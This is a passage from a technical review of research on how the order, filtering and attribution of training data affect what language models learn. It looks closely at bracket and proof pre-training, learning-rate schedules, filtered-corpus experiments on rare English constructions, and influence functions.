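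They also checked whether the order of the data changed the overall course of training. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint of the 14-million-parameter models, and fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five phases. Models trained on different orders all went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Since the phases describe weights and not abilities, this doesn't show that concepts emerged in the same order.

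### Brackets before text

Another way to put A first is to train a model on an artificial language before any ordinary text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) did this with strings of brackets in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. In the simplest language, the brackets nest, as in ((())). The language that worked best has many kinds of bracket, and the pairs can cross, as in ([{])}. Every bracket that opens has to close, so the model has to track which brackets are still open to predict the string, much as it has to track the subject of a long sentence to predict the verb.

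The researchers trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on brackets for 500 to 4,000 steps, and then on 665 million tokens of web text. Any benefit could have come from more training of any kind, so they ran several controls. Starting with random strings of digits or integers left the model with a higher loss on web text than no first stage. Starting with extra web text was less effective than starting with the two languages that had many kinds of bracket and, unlike them, didn't improve BLiMP scores.

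Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model needed the rule about matching brackets or just the typical patterns of symbols. They generated three sets of strings without the rule, which matched the bracket language's frequencies of single symbols, pairs and runs of three, respectively. All three worked less well than the real language, but the closer imitations worked better. Part of the benefit therefore comes from simple statistics and part from the rule. These strings are a stronger control than random strings because they differ much less from the bracket language.

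The amount of bracket training also mattered. With crossing brackets, 500 steps gave the best result of the four durations tested, and longer training on brackets made the model worse at learning from text. With a bracket stage of about 30 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters reached the baseline's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the baseline's 1.63 billion.

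To see whether the model reused what it had learned from brackets, the researchers found the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets, then continued training on web text. The finished model worked much better with only those heads than with only a random half, so the heads it used for brackets remained important for text. This is closer to evidence of a mechanism than a faster learning curve is, but it doesn't show that text requires those heads, because the baseline model learned from text without ever seeing a bracket language.

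### Logic before text

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) extended the idea to formal proofs and to much longer training. Each proof has up to 10 steps and uses rules from a library of 247, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P. Given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, the model has to produce the next step.

The researchers compared four versions of a model with 254 million parameters. One started directly with text, and the other three first trained on proofs, on bracket languages, or on simple algorithms such as sorting. After this first stage, the researchers reset the parts of those three models tied to the symbols to new random values and kept the rest. All four models trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

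The first stage hardly affected how well the models predicted text. Perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 11.18 for the baseline and 11.07 for both the proof and bracket versions. BLiMP scores also stayed similar, with all four models levelling off at around 80% within 25 billion tokens. The differences were larger on 17 tasks from Liu and colleagues' suite, where the proof version averaged 87.4%, the bracket version 80.3%, the baseline 77.3% and the algorithm version 76.8%.

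That lead is less certain than it looks, partly because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with a first stage reached 80%. They would have excluded any task that only the baseline learned. Some tasks also have very few questions. One has a single question, which is worth almost 6 points of the average if every task counts equally. Two others have six true-or-false questions each, so a model that guesses has about an 11% chance of reaching 80% on each.

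Their main result is that the proof version reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline. But the baseline finished training with an average below 80%. If both figures refer to the same average, the baseline must have reached 80% and then fallen below it, so the point at which it first reached 80% is not very meaningful. They trained each version only once on the full amount of text, so it is hard to tell how much that point varies by chance.

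The order in which tasks emerged is the most relevant measurement, because if practice with proofs in the first stage supplied something that certain tasks depend on, those tasks should have emerged earlier relative to the others. The rank correlation between the proof version and the baseline was .80 over 14 tasks, which corresponds to a typical shift of two or three places. The order was therefore broadly the same, though some tasks may really have moved. The correlation was also .80 for the bracket version, and it was .77 over 10 tasks for the algorithm version.

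The number of tasks varies between pairs of models, apparently because the calculation includes only tasks that both models learned. This restriction avoids a weakness of the earlier comparison between published models, in which tasks that neither model could do inflated the agreement.

Among the models with a first stage, the correlations ranged from .56 for proofs and brackets to .90 for proofs and algorithms. A correlation of .56 over 15 tasks means tasks typically moved about four places between the two orders. This movement might mean that proofs and brackets prepare a model for different tasks, or it might be chance. To find out, Cheng and colleagues would have to train at least two baseline models with different seeds and see how well the models' orders agree.

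### An added stage tests facilitation

Both of these studies train models on something else before text, but neither changes only the order. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the models that start with proofs, brackets or algorithms train on about 2.6 billion more tokens than the baseline. The comparison therefore tests facilitation, meaning whether adding formal data helps.

Extra training probably isn't the whole explanation. The model given a stage on algorithms finished no better than the baseline, even though that stage was slightly longer than the one on proofs. Hu and colleagues tested this more directly with a control that began with extra web text, but they couldn't tell whether the brackets had to come first. They acknowledge that they tested only separate blocks of brackets and text, and that mixing the two might work better.

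A test of order would give every model the same formal data, either before the text, mixed into it or after it. If mixing worked as well as starting with brackets, the benefit would come from the content of the formal data and not its position. Formal training is already unlikely to be a strict prerequisite for the grammar in BLiMP, since the models without it reached similar scores.

### A falling learning rate

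The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, usually falls during training, so late examples have less effect than early ones. If it falls in a straight line to zero, the first half of training accounts for three quarters of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last tenth accounts for 1%. In an A-then-B run, this could hide a benefit of learning A first, because B's data arrives when the model can no longer learn much from it.

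*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, which included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When mathematics made up 10% of the additional tokens, for instance, they could put it all in the last tenth of the additional training, or start earlier and make it half of the text in the last fifth.

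When the learning rate fell throughout the period, the model ended with a lower loss on mathematics if the researchers introduced the mathematics data earlier and mixed it with web text. When they repeated the same data schedules with a constant learning rate, the ranking reversed, and saving all the mathematics for the end worked best. This reversal also occurred with larger amounts of mathematics and with another type of model. The paper notes that Luo and colleagues had already observed in research on curricula that a low learning rate wastes the data that comes last.

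A curriculum that performs poorly may therefore have a good order but the wrong learning rate. Elgaar and Amiri's comparison has the same problem because they used Pythia's original learning rate schedule for every order. In a sorted run, the model always saw the later text at a low learning rate, whereas random order spread each kind of text across the whole schedule.

The simplest remedy is to keep the learning rate constant until the model has finished both blocks. In the experiments with mathematics, the best schedules kept the rate high after the new data arrived and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training. The three-block design also helps, because the model trains on B's data at the same learning rate in the orders A, B, R and R, B, A, even if the rate falls over the run.

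### Forgetting

A model can also lose what it learned in an early block. In the experiments with mathematics, loss on web text was higher when mathematical text replaced more of the web text towards the end of training, whether the learning rate fell or stayed constant. The *CurLL* models that trained on one school stage after another also forgot some of what they had learned in the first stage.

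Forgetting can make the results misleading in either order. A model trained on B and then A may learn B but forget it while training on A. Someone who tested only the finished model would conclude that it had never learned B, and might take this as evidence that A has to come first. A model trained on A and then B may forget A before it has seen enough of B's data to benefit. It would then take as long to learn B as it would after training on unrelated text, even if knowing A helps.

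Researchers can detect both problems by testing A and B at regular checkpoints, including one at the end of each block. If the model has forgotten A by the time it trains on B, they can include a small share of A's examples in B's block. The control run should then include the same share of unrelated text, so that both models see the same number of examples of B per step. This makes the order slightly less strict, but the model will retain A while it trains on B.

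### An advantage for recent data

The last block can have an advantage simply because it is recent. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured finished models' loss on their training batches, in the original order. With a learning rate that stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, the models fitted the last batches much more closely than the rest. When the rate fell to zero, this didn't happen, and the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end.

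*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) used the same kind of measurement to decide where to put good data. The researchers trained several models, inserting the same high-quality text into a different tenth of training in each. The text helped most when placed where a finished model's loss on its own training data was lowest. With a learning rate that falls in steps, that point can come well before the end of training. The researchers could also predict how this loss varies over the course of training from the settings of the training algorithm, without training a model for every position.

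Keeping the learning rate constant avoids the problem of a falling rate but strengthens the advantage of recent data. An A-then-B run will tend to score higher on B at the end than a B-then-A run, whether or not A helps the model learn B. One solution is to finish every run with the same block of mixed text and lower the learning rate to zero only during that block. Another is to compare how much of B's data each model needed to pass the test, instead of their final scores.

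In the three-block design, B's data is equally recent in both orders, but the data that follows it differs. If A's text contains material that refreshes B, the R, B, A model will have an advantage at the end of training. Testing each model as soon as it finishes B's block avoids this.

### Abrupt changes of data

A sudden change of text may also disrupt training, and the model may need time to adjust before it benefits from the new block, though the evidence for this is weaker. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment that raised the share of carefully selected text in the last 10% of training. This improved benchmark scores when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then fell. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually along a curve, the model did slightly worse than it did without the change in data.

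The researchers conjecture that the model needed time to adapt and that the learning rate was too low for this under the cosine schedule. A simpler explanation for the lack of benefit is that the model could hardly learn from the new text. Their cosine schedule ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate, and the rate was already down to about 12% of the peak when the last tenth of training began, whereas under the other schedule it was still at its peak. This doesn't explain why the score fell slightly, but a small drop in a single comparison may be noise.

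Researchers can reduce the risk by changing the mixture gradually. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* includes a version in which the share of mathematics rises linearly from zero. This gradual increase must last twice as long as the mathematics phase after a sudden switch to use the same amount of mathematics and end at the same share, so the new data has to start earlier. Every order in an experiment therefore needs the same kind of transition.

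A gradual transition makes the blocks overlap. If some of A's examples arrive while the model is still training on B, the model may learn A before the researchers have finished testing whether it can learn B without A. Researchers can instead keep the switch abrupt and choose unrelated text that differs from B's data about as much as A's data does. Both models then have to adjust to a similar change when they reach B's block, so any delay they share comes from the switch and not from the lack of A.

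## Removing categories of training data

When researchers reorder training data, the model usually still sees examples of concept A at some point. Removing those examples for the whole run comes closest to testing whether another concept depends on A, provided the model then fails to learn A. In a simpler experiment, researchers delete the examples of one construction and then test the model on that construction to see how often models learn it anyway.

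### Deleting a construction's own examples

In 2024, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues introduced Filtered Corpus Training, a method for removing categories of training data. Jumelet's *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains it with the sentence "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model should prefer this to "A sketch of lights don't appear" because the subject is the singular "sketch", even though the plural "lights" is closer to the verb.

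The researchers use a parser to find and delete every sentence in a Wikipedia corpus where a prepositional phrase, such as "of lights", modifies the subject of a verb. They train a new model on the remaining text, test it on minimal pairs containing that construction, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

The filtered training data has no sentences in which a verb agrees with its subject across a prepositional phrase. It still includes verbs that agree with simpler subjects, as well as prepositional phrases attached to objects, as in "She bought a sketch of lights". If the model has learned both patterns in a general form, it can combine them and choose "doesn't".

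The researchers wrote 15 filters. The table shows five of them, with the related evidence that each one left in the corpus.

| Ability tested | Sentences removed | Share of sentences | Evidence left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Subjects with a prepositional phrase | 18.5% | Such phrases in objects, agreement with simpler subjects |
| Agreement with certain nouns | Those nouns as subjects | 11.3% | The same nouns elsewhere, agreement with other nouns |
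| "At least" and "at most" under negation | Such phrases in objects | 7.3% | Unclear |
| Passives of certain verbs | Those verbs in the passive | 2.7% | Passives of other verbs |
| "Ever" in questions | Questions with "ever" and similar words | 0.01% | "Ever" after "only" or "not" |

The filters lowered accuracy only slightly, both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. The transformers were better at predicting text under every filter, but they didn't retain more accuracy than the LSTMs on the filtered constructions. How well a model predicts text overall is therefore a poor guide to how well it learns from indirect evidence.

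Language models usually still learn a grammatical construction when its examples are removed from the training data. An experimenter who removes sentences containing construction A to test whether learning construction B depends on it can therefore expect the manipulation check, which tests whether the removal kept the model from learning A, to fail often.

The small loss is less surprising for some filters than for others. Three of the 15 removed only about one sentence in 10,000. A model trained on the full text had hardly more direct evidence than the filtered one, so it probably learned the pattern mostly from other sentences too. Many of the filters were also narrow. The filter for questions left "ever" in place after "only" and "not", which gave the model other examples of where the word can go.

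In 2026, however, Sindlinger and colleagues filtered a much larger corpus to remove negative polarity items, a class of words that includes "ever", and accuracy fell almost to chance. One possible reason is that their filter left less related evidence, though the corpora also differed in other ways. Whether a model can learn a concept without examples of it seems to depend on the concept and on how broad the filter is.

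However, the broad concepts most likely to support many others tend to be common, which makes them the hardest to remove. In the example with the sketch, general subject-verb agreement is a more interesting candidate prerequisite than agreement across one kind of phrase. But most English sentences in the present tense contain some evidence of agreement, and removing them all would leave a very strange corpus.

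### "Let alone": form without meaning

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, used filtering to study a much rarer construction, and tested models on its meaning as well as its form. The phrase "let alone", as in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", occurs fewer than 300 times in BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words, which is roughly as much language as an English speaker encounters by adolescence. The researchers trained two 97-million-parameter models, with different seeds, on each version of the corpus.

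"Let alone" joins phrases much as "and" does, but with restrictions. It normally needs a negation, it can't join two full clauses, and it can't appear in a cleft sentence such as "It is the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses that I couldn't afford". To test the need for negation, Scivetti and colleagues changed "couldn't" to "could" in two versions of a sentence, one with "let alone" and one with "and", and measured how much each version's score fell. The model was correct if the score fell more for the "let alone" version. Each sentence mentioned two objects of different colours, and the model had to be correct with the colours in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

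To test meaning, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two follow-up sentences. "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier, so the model should assign a higher probability to "The red crate is heavier than the blue crate" than to the reverse. The researchers again compared this preference with the model's preference when "and" replaced "let alone", since "and" doesn't imply that either crate is heavier.

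The table gives the percentage of items correct. The control column covers a change that "let alone" allows, as in "let alone you the red crate", so its score should be near 25%.

| Removed from the corpus | Needs negation | No full clauses | No clefts | Control | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 37.5 | 4.9 |
| "Let alone" and three similar phrases | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 58.1 | 9.3 |
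| Those phrases and simple comparatives | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 42.4 | 11.2 |
| Every "let" | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Every "alone" | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Every "let" and every "alone" | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 6.4 |

The three similar phrases are "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention". Models trained without any of the four phrases still scored above 90% on every restriction, which agrees with the 2024 finding that models can learn a construction's form from indirect evidence. Removing comparatives with "more than" and "less than" lowered scores by another 5 to 7 points. There was no comparison run with random sentences removed. The comparatives filter took out only about half a percent of the corpus, so lost text is unlikely to explain much of the drop, but chance differences between runs could. The score on full clauses rose by more than 9 points when the phrases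 were removed, which is hard to explain as an effect of losing evidence.

The score for negation also overstates what the models know about "let alone". Models that had never seen either word still scored 62.9%, far above 25%. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that "and" may be slightly odd in negative sentences, where English often uses "or". Models could then score above 25% by knowing this about "and".

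Scivetti and colleagues interpret the last three rows as strong evidence that the construction depends on the ordinary uses of "let" and "alone". The evidence seems weaker than that, because a model that knew nothing about the phrase should score about 25%, not 0%. The control scores also fell to zero, even though the controls involve no restriction that the model could have forgotten.

A likelier explanation is that the score is an average per word, and a word the model never trained on may lower the total by a large, fixed amount, which a longer sentence spreads over more words. Suppose two unfamiliar words lower the total by 10. The average then falls by 0.91 in the basic sentence about the crates, which has 11 words, but by only 0.71 in the version with two full clauses, which has 14. The longer sentence will therefore score relatively better with "let alone" than with "and", and the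 model will get the item wrong. Clefts and the control also lengthen the sentence, and the scores on both fell sharply. Removing "not" doesn't lengthen it, and that score stayed high. One result doesn't fit this explanation, because the models without either word scored 25.9% on a second control, which joins verb phrases. Still, these rows are poor evidence about what the construction depends on.

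The small models failed the test of meaning even when trained on all the data. They scored 4.9%, which is below chance, but they had hardly any preference between the two follow-ups. If their slight preferences came mainly from the colour words, swapping the colours would turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and few items would count as correct in both orders. The test is solvable, since GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, chose the right follow-up 94% of the time when prompted with the question.

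Since the full-data model never learned the meaning, removing data can't show what learning it depends on. The result still limits what one can infer from the tests of form, here and in the 2024 studies, because a model may place a phrase correctly without having learned anything about what it implies.

### Removing a suspected source: "a beautiful five days"

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is unusual English because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and a number normally comes before an adjective. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed such phrases from the BabyLM corpus, then also removed more common constructions that might teach a model to accept them. Scivetti and colleagues later based much of their design on this study, including the corpus and the type of model.

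Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of the corpus's 11.5 million utterances. Each item in their test compares a correct phrase with four corrupted ones. One has the adjective and number in the wrong order, and the other three lack the article, the adjective and the number respectively. The model has to score the correct phrase above all four, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

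Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, averaged over three seeds, while models trained without the 2,448 examples scored 47%. Each correct answer requires four correct comparisons, which makes the drop look larger than it is. If the model's mistakes on the four comparisons were independent, 70% would correspond to about 91% on each comparison and 47% to about 83%. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%, so the phrase isn't easy to predict from neighbouring words.

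People accept a phrase like "a mere five days" but reject "a blue five pencils", because "blue" describes each pencil rather than the five together. Models trained without any examples of the construction also showed this preference.

Misra and Mahowald tested whether a model can learn any word order about as easily as the one in "a whopping ninety pages". They replaced such phrases with orders that English doesn't allow, such as "a ninety whopping pages" in one corpus and "ninety whopping a pages" in another. They kept the words and the number of examples the same, and corrupted the test items for the new orders in the same way.

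The models learned these orders less well. Those trained on the pattern "ninety whopping a pages" scored 37% on it but about 43% on the real English order, which they had never seen. A model can therefore do better on a construction with no examples in its training data than on one with more than 2,000, if the rest of the language supports it. This is good evidence that other sentences in the corpus teach something relevant, but it doesn't show which ones.

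Misra and Mahowald identified several kinds of phrases that might help a model learn the target phrase. For example, "a few days" also puts "a" before a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way to go" treats a plural measurement as a single thing. They removed each of these categories from a corpus that already lacked the target phrase, and trained new models. The table lists the removed categories and how many times each occurs in BabyLM.

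| Removed in addition to the target phrase | Example | Occurrences | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern with "the" or a similar word | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar words with plurals | a few plums | 55,373 | Large |
| Those phrases and measurements treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough cases of "a" before an adjective to make it as rare as "a" before a number | a beautiful day | 571,874 | Large |
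| Random utterances | | 571,874 | Small |

After each removal, they repeated some of the remaining utterances until the model trained on exactly as many tokens as before. The repeated text has less variety than the text it replaces, but the random control accounts for this difference. The control is also a demanding comparison for the smaller categories, since it removed about nine times as many utterances as the measurement filter and still did less harm.

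To measure the effect, they used a score that adjusts for how common the words are. For a phrase *C* of |*C*| words, the score is

(1/|*C*|) × log [*p*ₘ(*C* | preceding words) / *p*ᵤ(*C*)]

where *p*ₘ is the language model's probability for the phrase and *p*ᵤ is the probability one would get from the frequency of each word alone. If the logarithms are −24 and −36 for a phrase of four words, the score is 12/4, or 3. Removing the measurements made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Misra and Mahowald conclude that models learn the rare phrase partly from common relatives.

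The experiment gives good evidence that the removed sentences helped the model, but it leaves open whether the model needed the concept behind them. Those sentences presumably teach that English can treat a plural measurement as a unit, but the model could have learned this from other text. The paper reports no test of whether it did, such as checking whether the model prefers "Five miles is a long way" to "Five miles are a long way".

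For these runs, Misra and Mahowald report the average score of the correct phrases, not the percentage of items on which a model preferred them to the corrupted versions. Removing data could lower the scores of both kinds of phrase equally and leave the model's preference unchanged. A lower average therefore can't show that the model failed to learn the construction, which is the evidence needed to call the removed data a strict prerequisite.

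The related sentences mattered much less when the target phrase stayed in the corpus. Removing the measurements still had a significant effect, but most scores stayed close to those of the full-data model. Direct examples and common related sentences thus seem to support the same ability and to be partly interchangeable. Removing only the related sentences would have shown little dependence on them.

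The effect of removing data also depends on which examples remain. In another experiment, the researchers split the 2,448 examples into halves and trained models on one half or the other. One half used many different words in the construction and the other repeated the same few, such as "a great many things". Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher scores to new phrases, though variety in the numbers made little difference. A filter that happens to remove the most varied examples may therefore do more damage than one that removes the same number of repetitive examples.

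In a later study (2025), Yao, Misra and colleagues extended the finding from "let alone" to a much more common construction, the dative alternation, which is the choice between "Lucy gave Divya a bag" and "Lucy gave a bag to Divya". They found that direct and indirect evidence both contribute to models' preferences between the two.

### Which verbs can be passive

Part of knowing a language's grammar is knowing what speakers don't say. Almost any English verb that takes an object has a passive, but nobody says "One hour was lasted by the meeting". *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) notes that some linguists argue people learn only from examples of acceptable language, called positive evidence. If so, people have to infer that "last" is an exception without being told. They can't infer this just from never having heard its passive, because most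 people have never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, and they accept it.

*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) tested two explanations of how learners come to find some verbs unacceptable in the passive. Under the entrenchment hypothesis, a learner who often meets a verb in the active but hardly ever in the passive concludes that the passive is unacceptable. Under the affectedness hypothesis, acceptability depends on whether the verb describes something that changes its object, as "drop" does in "drop a cup" but "last" does not in "last an hour". These two factors usually occur together, because verbs that don't affect their objects are rare in the passive, but changing the training text can separate them.

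The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 117 million parameters on 100 million words of web text, using five seeds for each corpus. They measured each verb's passive drop, which is how much lower the model scores a passive sentence than the matching active one. Across 28 verbs, the full-data models' drops correlated at .91 with those of English speakers, which shows that these models had learned the exceptions.

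To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen gave an ordinary verb the statistics of an exceptional one. In the original corpus, their parser found "last" in 723 active sentences with an object and in 4 passives, a ratio of about 181 to 1. For "drop", it found 3,279 actives and 1,146 passives. They randomly removed a few of the actives and all but 18 of the passives, which gave "drop" the same ratio. They did this for 12 pairs of verbs.

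In every pair, the altered verb's passive drop grew by 2 to 4 points on the models' logarithmic scale, while other verbs didn't change significantly. But only one pair, "hit" and "resemble", ended up equally unacceptable in the passive, and that was partly because the drop for "resemble" had shrunk. Matching the ratio to that of a real exception makes the result more informative than removing an arbitrary number of sentences, because it shows both that frequency has an effect and that it accounts for only part of the exception.

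The test of affectedness replaced words instead of removing a category. The researchers replaced verbs like "drop" in active sentences with an exceptional verb, so that a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. The exceptional verb then appeared with subjects that act and objects that are acted on. They removed an equal number of the verb's original active sentences to keep its ratio of actives to passives the same. They changed 30% of these sentences in one version and 70% in another.

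The altered verbs' average passive drop fell by 1.25 points in the 30% version and 2.53 points in the 70% version, compared with less than 0.2 points for unaltered verbs. This effect came from "cost" and "resemble", while "last" showed no consistent change. Leong and Linzen suggest that this is because "last" usually appears without an object, as in "benefits that last longer". Changing 70% of its active sentences with objects changed only 9.1% of all its occurrences. Because the intervention changed so few uses of "last", the null result for that verb is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

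A third experiment supports the affectedness hypothesis less than Leong and Linzen claim. They added an invented verb to the corpus in up to 2,000 sentences, all of them active. The more often the verb appeared, the less acceptable its passive was to the models, as entrenchment predicts. But acceptability dropped more when the verb appeared in sentences with a strongly affected object, the opposite of what affectedness predicts. This effect was barely significant (p = .049), and the researchers tested the two groups of models on different sentences, so it may be an accident. Either way, the evidence for affectedness comes mainly from "cost" and "resemble".

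None of these experiments tests whether one ability requires another. The frequency of a verb's passives is a property of the text, so counting the sentences after filtering is enough to check that intervention. Leong and Linzen also estimated how accurate their parser was. Affectedness is closer to a concept, since it concerns what the model has learned about the verb's meaning. Checking that intervention would require showing that the model now treats "last" as something that happens to its object. The experiment measured only the acceptability of passives, so a change in which nouns the model expects around the verb could explain the result equally well.

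### Grammar as a source of verb meaning

*The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, August 2025) tests whether language models use grammar to learn what verbs mean. This idea, called syntactic bootstrapping, comes from research on children. A child who hears a verb followed by a whole clause, as in "She thinks that it's raining", may infer that the verb describes a mental state.

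The researchers trained models on text in which they had disrupted either syntactic information or information about which words occur together. Representations of verbs suffered more from losing the syntactic cues, and verbs for mental states suffered more than verbs for physical actions. Nouns suffered more from losing the co-occurrence cues. This contrast serves as a control, because if disrupting syntax had just made the text harder to learn from, nouns should also have suffered more from losing the syntactic cues.

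This supports facilitation, since syntactic cues in the text help a model represent verbs. To show that knowledge of syntax is a prerequisite, researchers would also need to confirm that the models trained on disrupted text had not learned the relevant grammar. They would then need to show that these models had not learned the verbs' meanings at all, rather than learning them less accurately.

### Leakage

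A filter leaks when it misses some examples of the category. Misra and Mahowald found this hard to avoid. To find what their filter missed, they searched for any "a" or "an" that came before a number and a plural noun, and checked the results by hand. Their first filter had caught 29 of 49 real examples. The 20 it missed included phrases with unusual modifiers or punctuation. A second version caught 18 of 24, and the final one caught 17 of 18.

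Eighteen examples are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of examples that the filter caught could plausibly be as low as 73%, in which case about 900 would have stayed in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald assumed they had missed 300 and tested whether that many could matter. They replaced 300 of the 2,448 examples with one of the impossible word orders, as if those were leftovers from an imperfect filter. The models' scores hardly changed.

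This test is sensible, but it probably underestimates the effect of a real leak. Little else in English supports the impossible orders, and models learned them rather poorly even from the full set of examples. Three hundred real examples might teach a model more, because it can combine them with what it has learned from "a few days" and similar phrases.

Leakage is more serious when the category is more common. In a corpus of 2.4 million sentences, a construction that occurs in 18.5% of them has 444,000 examples. A filter that catches 99% of those would leave 4,440, more than all the examples of "a beautiful five days" in BabyLM. Jumelet reports that the filters for Filtered Corpus Training match between 92% and 100% of the test sentences they target. Those sentences come from simple templates, and a parser is likely to make more mistakes on Wikipedia text.

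Parser errors also distort counts when a category is rare. Leong and Linzen checked 500 sentences that their parser had labelled as passive and found only 10 mistakes. But the ratio for "last" depends on just four passives. If two of those were mislabelled, the true ratio would be about 360 to 1 instead of 181 to 1, and the altered version of "drop" would have kept twice as many passives as it should have.

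### Removing too much

Researchers can avoid leaks by writing broader filters that also catch some sentences without the construction. Jumelet prefers these because they make it more likely that the model never sees an example. However, they also remove other evidence from the training data. Even a perfect filter does this, because it deletes whole sentences, with all the vocabulary and grammar they contain.

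The deleted sentences may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as length. Jumelet cut all the corpora to the same number of lines, but the one without prepositional phrases in subjects still had 4.2% fewer tokens than the full one. The deleted sentences made up 18.5% of all sentences, so they must have been about 18% longer than average. Longer sentences contain more clauses and more distance between related words, so removing them could weaken the model's learning of many kinds of complex grammar at once.

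A random control of the same size corrects only for the amount of text. Dai and colleagues also matched their control to the length and vocabulary of the removed utterances, but Misra and Mahowald did not. Leong and Linzen didn't replace the sentences they removed, but this is less of a concern because they removed only a few thousand from a corpus of millions, and the results for the verbs they left alone hardly changed.

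Replacing words avoids some of these problems because the rest of each sentence remains, as when Misra and Mahowald reordered the words of their phrase and Leong and Linzen swapped one verb for another. But replacement also adds false evidence. A model that reads about a bomb being "lasted" into the water loses an example of "drop" and gains a misleading example of "last", so either could explain a change in its scores.

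### Changed word frequencies

Filtering changes how often the remaining words occur, and a test may measure that change instead of grammar. A corpus without phrases like "a few days" contains "few" less often, so a model trained on it will assign "few" a lower probability in any context. Misra and Mahowald's score corrects for this by using word frequencies recalculated for each filtered corpus.

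In BabyLM, "a" comes before an adjective 14.6 times as often as before a number, which alone could lead a model to prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days". When the researchers removed enough text to make the two pairings equally common, scores fell sharply, both for the transformers and for simple models that count four-word sequences. Part of the drop may therefore come from short word sequences rather than grammar. The other removals had little effect on the simple models, so frequency is a less likely explanation for those results.

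The "let alone" experiment is an extreme case because the removal leaves the model with no training on a word in the test. Researchers can avoid this by removing a word only from the construction under study and checking that it still occurs often enough elsewhere. They can also test the same words outside the construction. If those scores also fall, the model has lost something more general than the concept.

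All these filters are also limited to removing what a researcher has thought of. Misra and Mahowald expected "the beautiful five days" to help a model accept "a beautiful five days", but it made almost no difference. Other sentences may have helped a great deal without anyone suspecting it, so Dai and colleagues choose sentences by their estimated influence on the model instead of by grammatical category.

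## Using attribution to find what a concept depends on

Training-data attribution lets researchers find helpful sentences that they wouldn't have thought to remove. They choose one of the model's abilities and score every training sentence by how much it contributes to that ability. They can then remove the highest-scoring sentences, whatever they contain, and retrain the model.

The obvious way to score a sentence is to retrain the model without it and measure the difference. Doing this for every sentence in the corpus that Dai and colleagues used would take 2.4 million training runs. An influence function estimates the difference using a single trained model.

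### How an influence function scores a sentence

Suppose training has reached the lowest possible average loss over *N* sentences. Each sentence *i* has a gradient *g*ᵢ, a list of numbers that describes how its loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. At the minimum, the gradients of all the sentences average to zero. Removing sentence *i* takes away its contribution to that average, *g*ᵢ/*N*, so the parameters have to move to a point where the remaining gradients average to zero.

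How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves steeply, a small move restores the balance, and where it is nearly flat, only a large move will. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of these curvatures for every pair of parameters, and multiplying by its inverse turns the imbalance into a movement of the parameters. Multiplying that movement by *q*, the gradient of the behaviour under study, gives the estimated change in the behaviour *f*:

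*f*(without *i*) − *f*(with *i*) ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ

If *f* is the model's loss on a grammar test, a positive score means that removing the sentence would raise the loss, so the sentence helps.

The inverse Hessian can change which sentences rank highest. For example, a model might have two parameters that matter equally for the test, so that *q* is 1 for both, while the loss has a curvature of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. One sentence has a gradient of 2 on the first parameter only, and another has a gradient of 1 on the second only. Leaving out the division by *N*, their scores are 2 and 1 without the inverse Hessian, and 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4 with it. The second sentence matters more because the rest of the data only weakly constrains its parameter.

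For a model with 67 million parameters, the Hessian has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, too many to invert it directly. Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its full table of curvatures would have 348 billion entries. EK-FAC approximates this table using two smaller ones of 590,000 entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then uses the data to correct the curvature in the main directions. It also needs damping, a small constant added to the curvature so that flat directions don't produce enormous scores.

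Dai and colleagues excluded the word representations and the output layer from the calculation. These contain more than half of the model's parameters, so the scores may underestimate what the model learns about particular words from sentences.

### Why the score does not predict retraining

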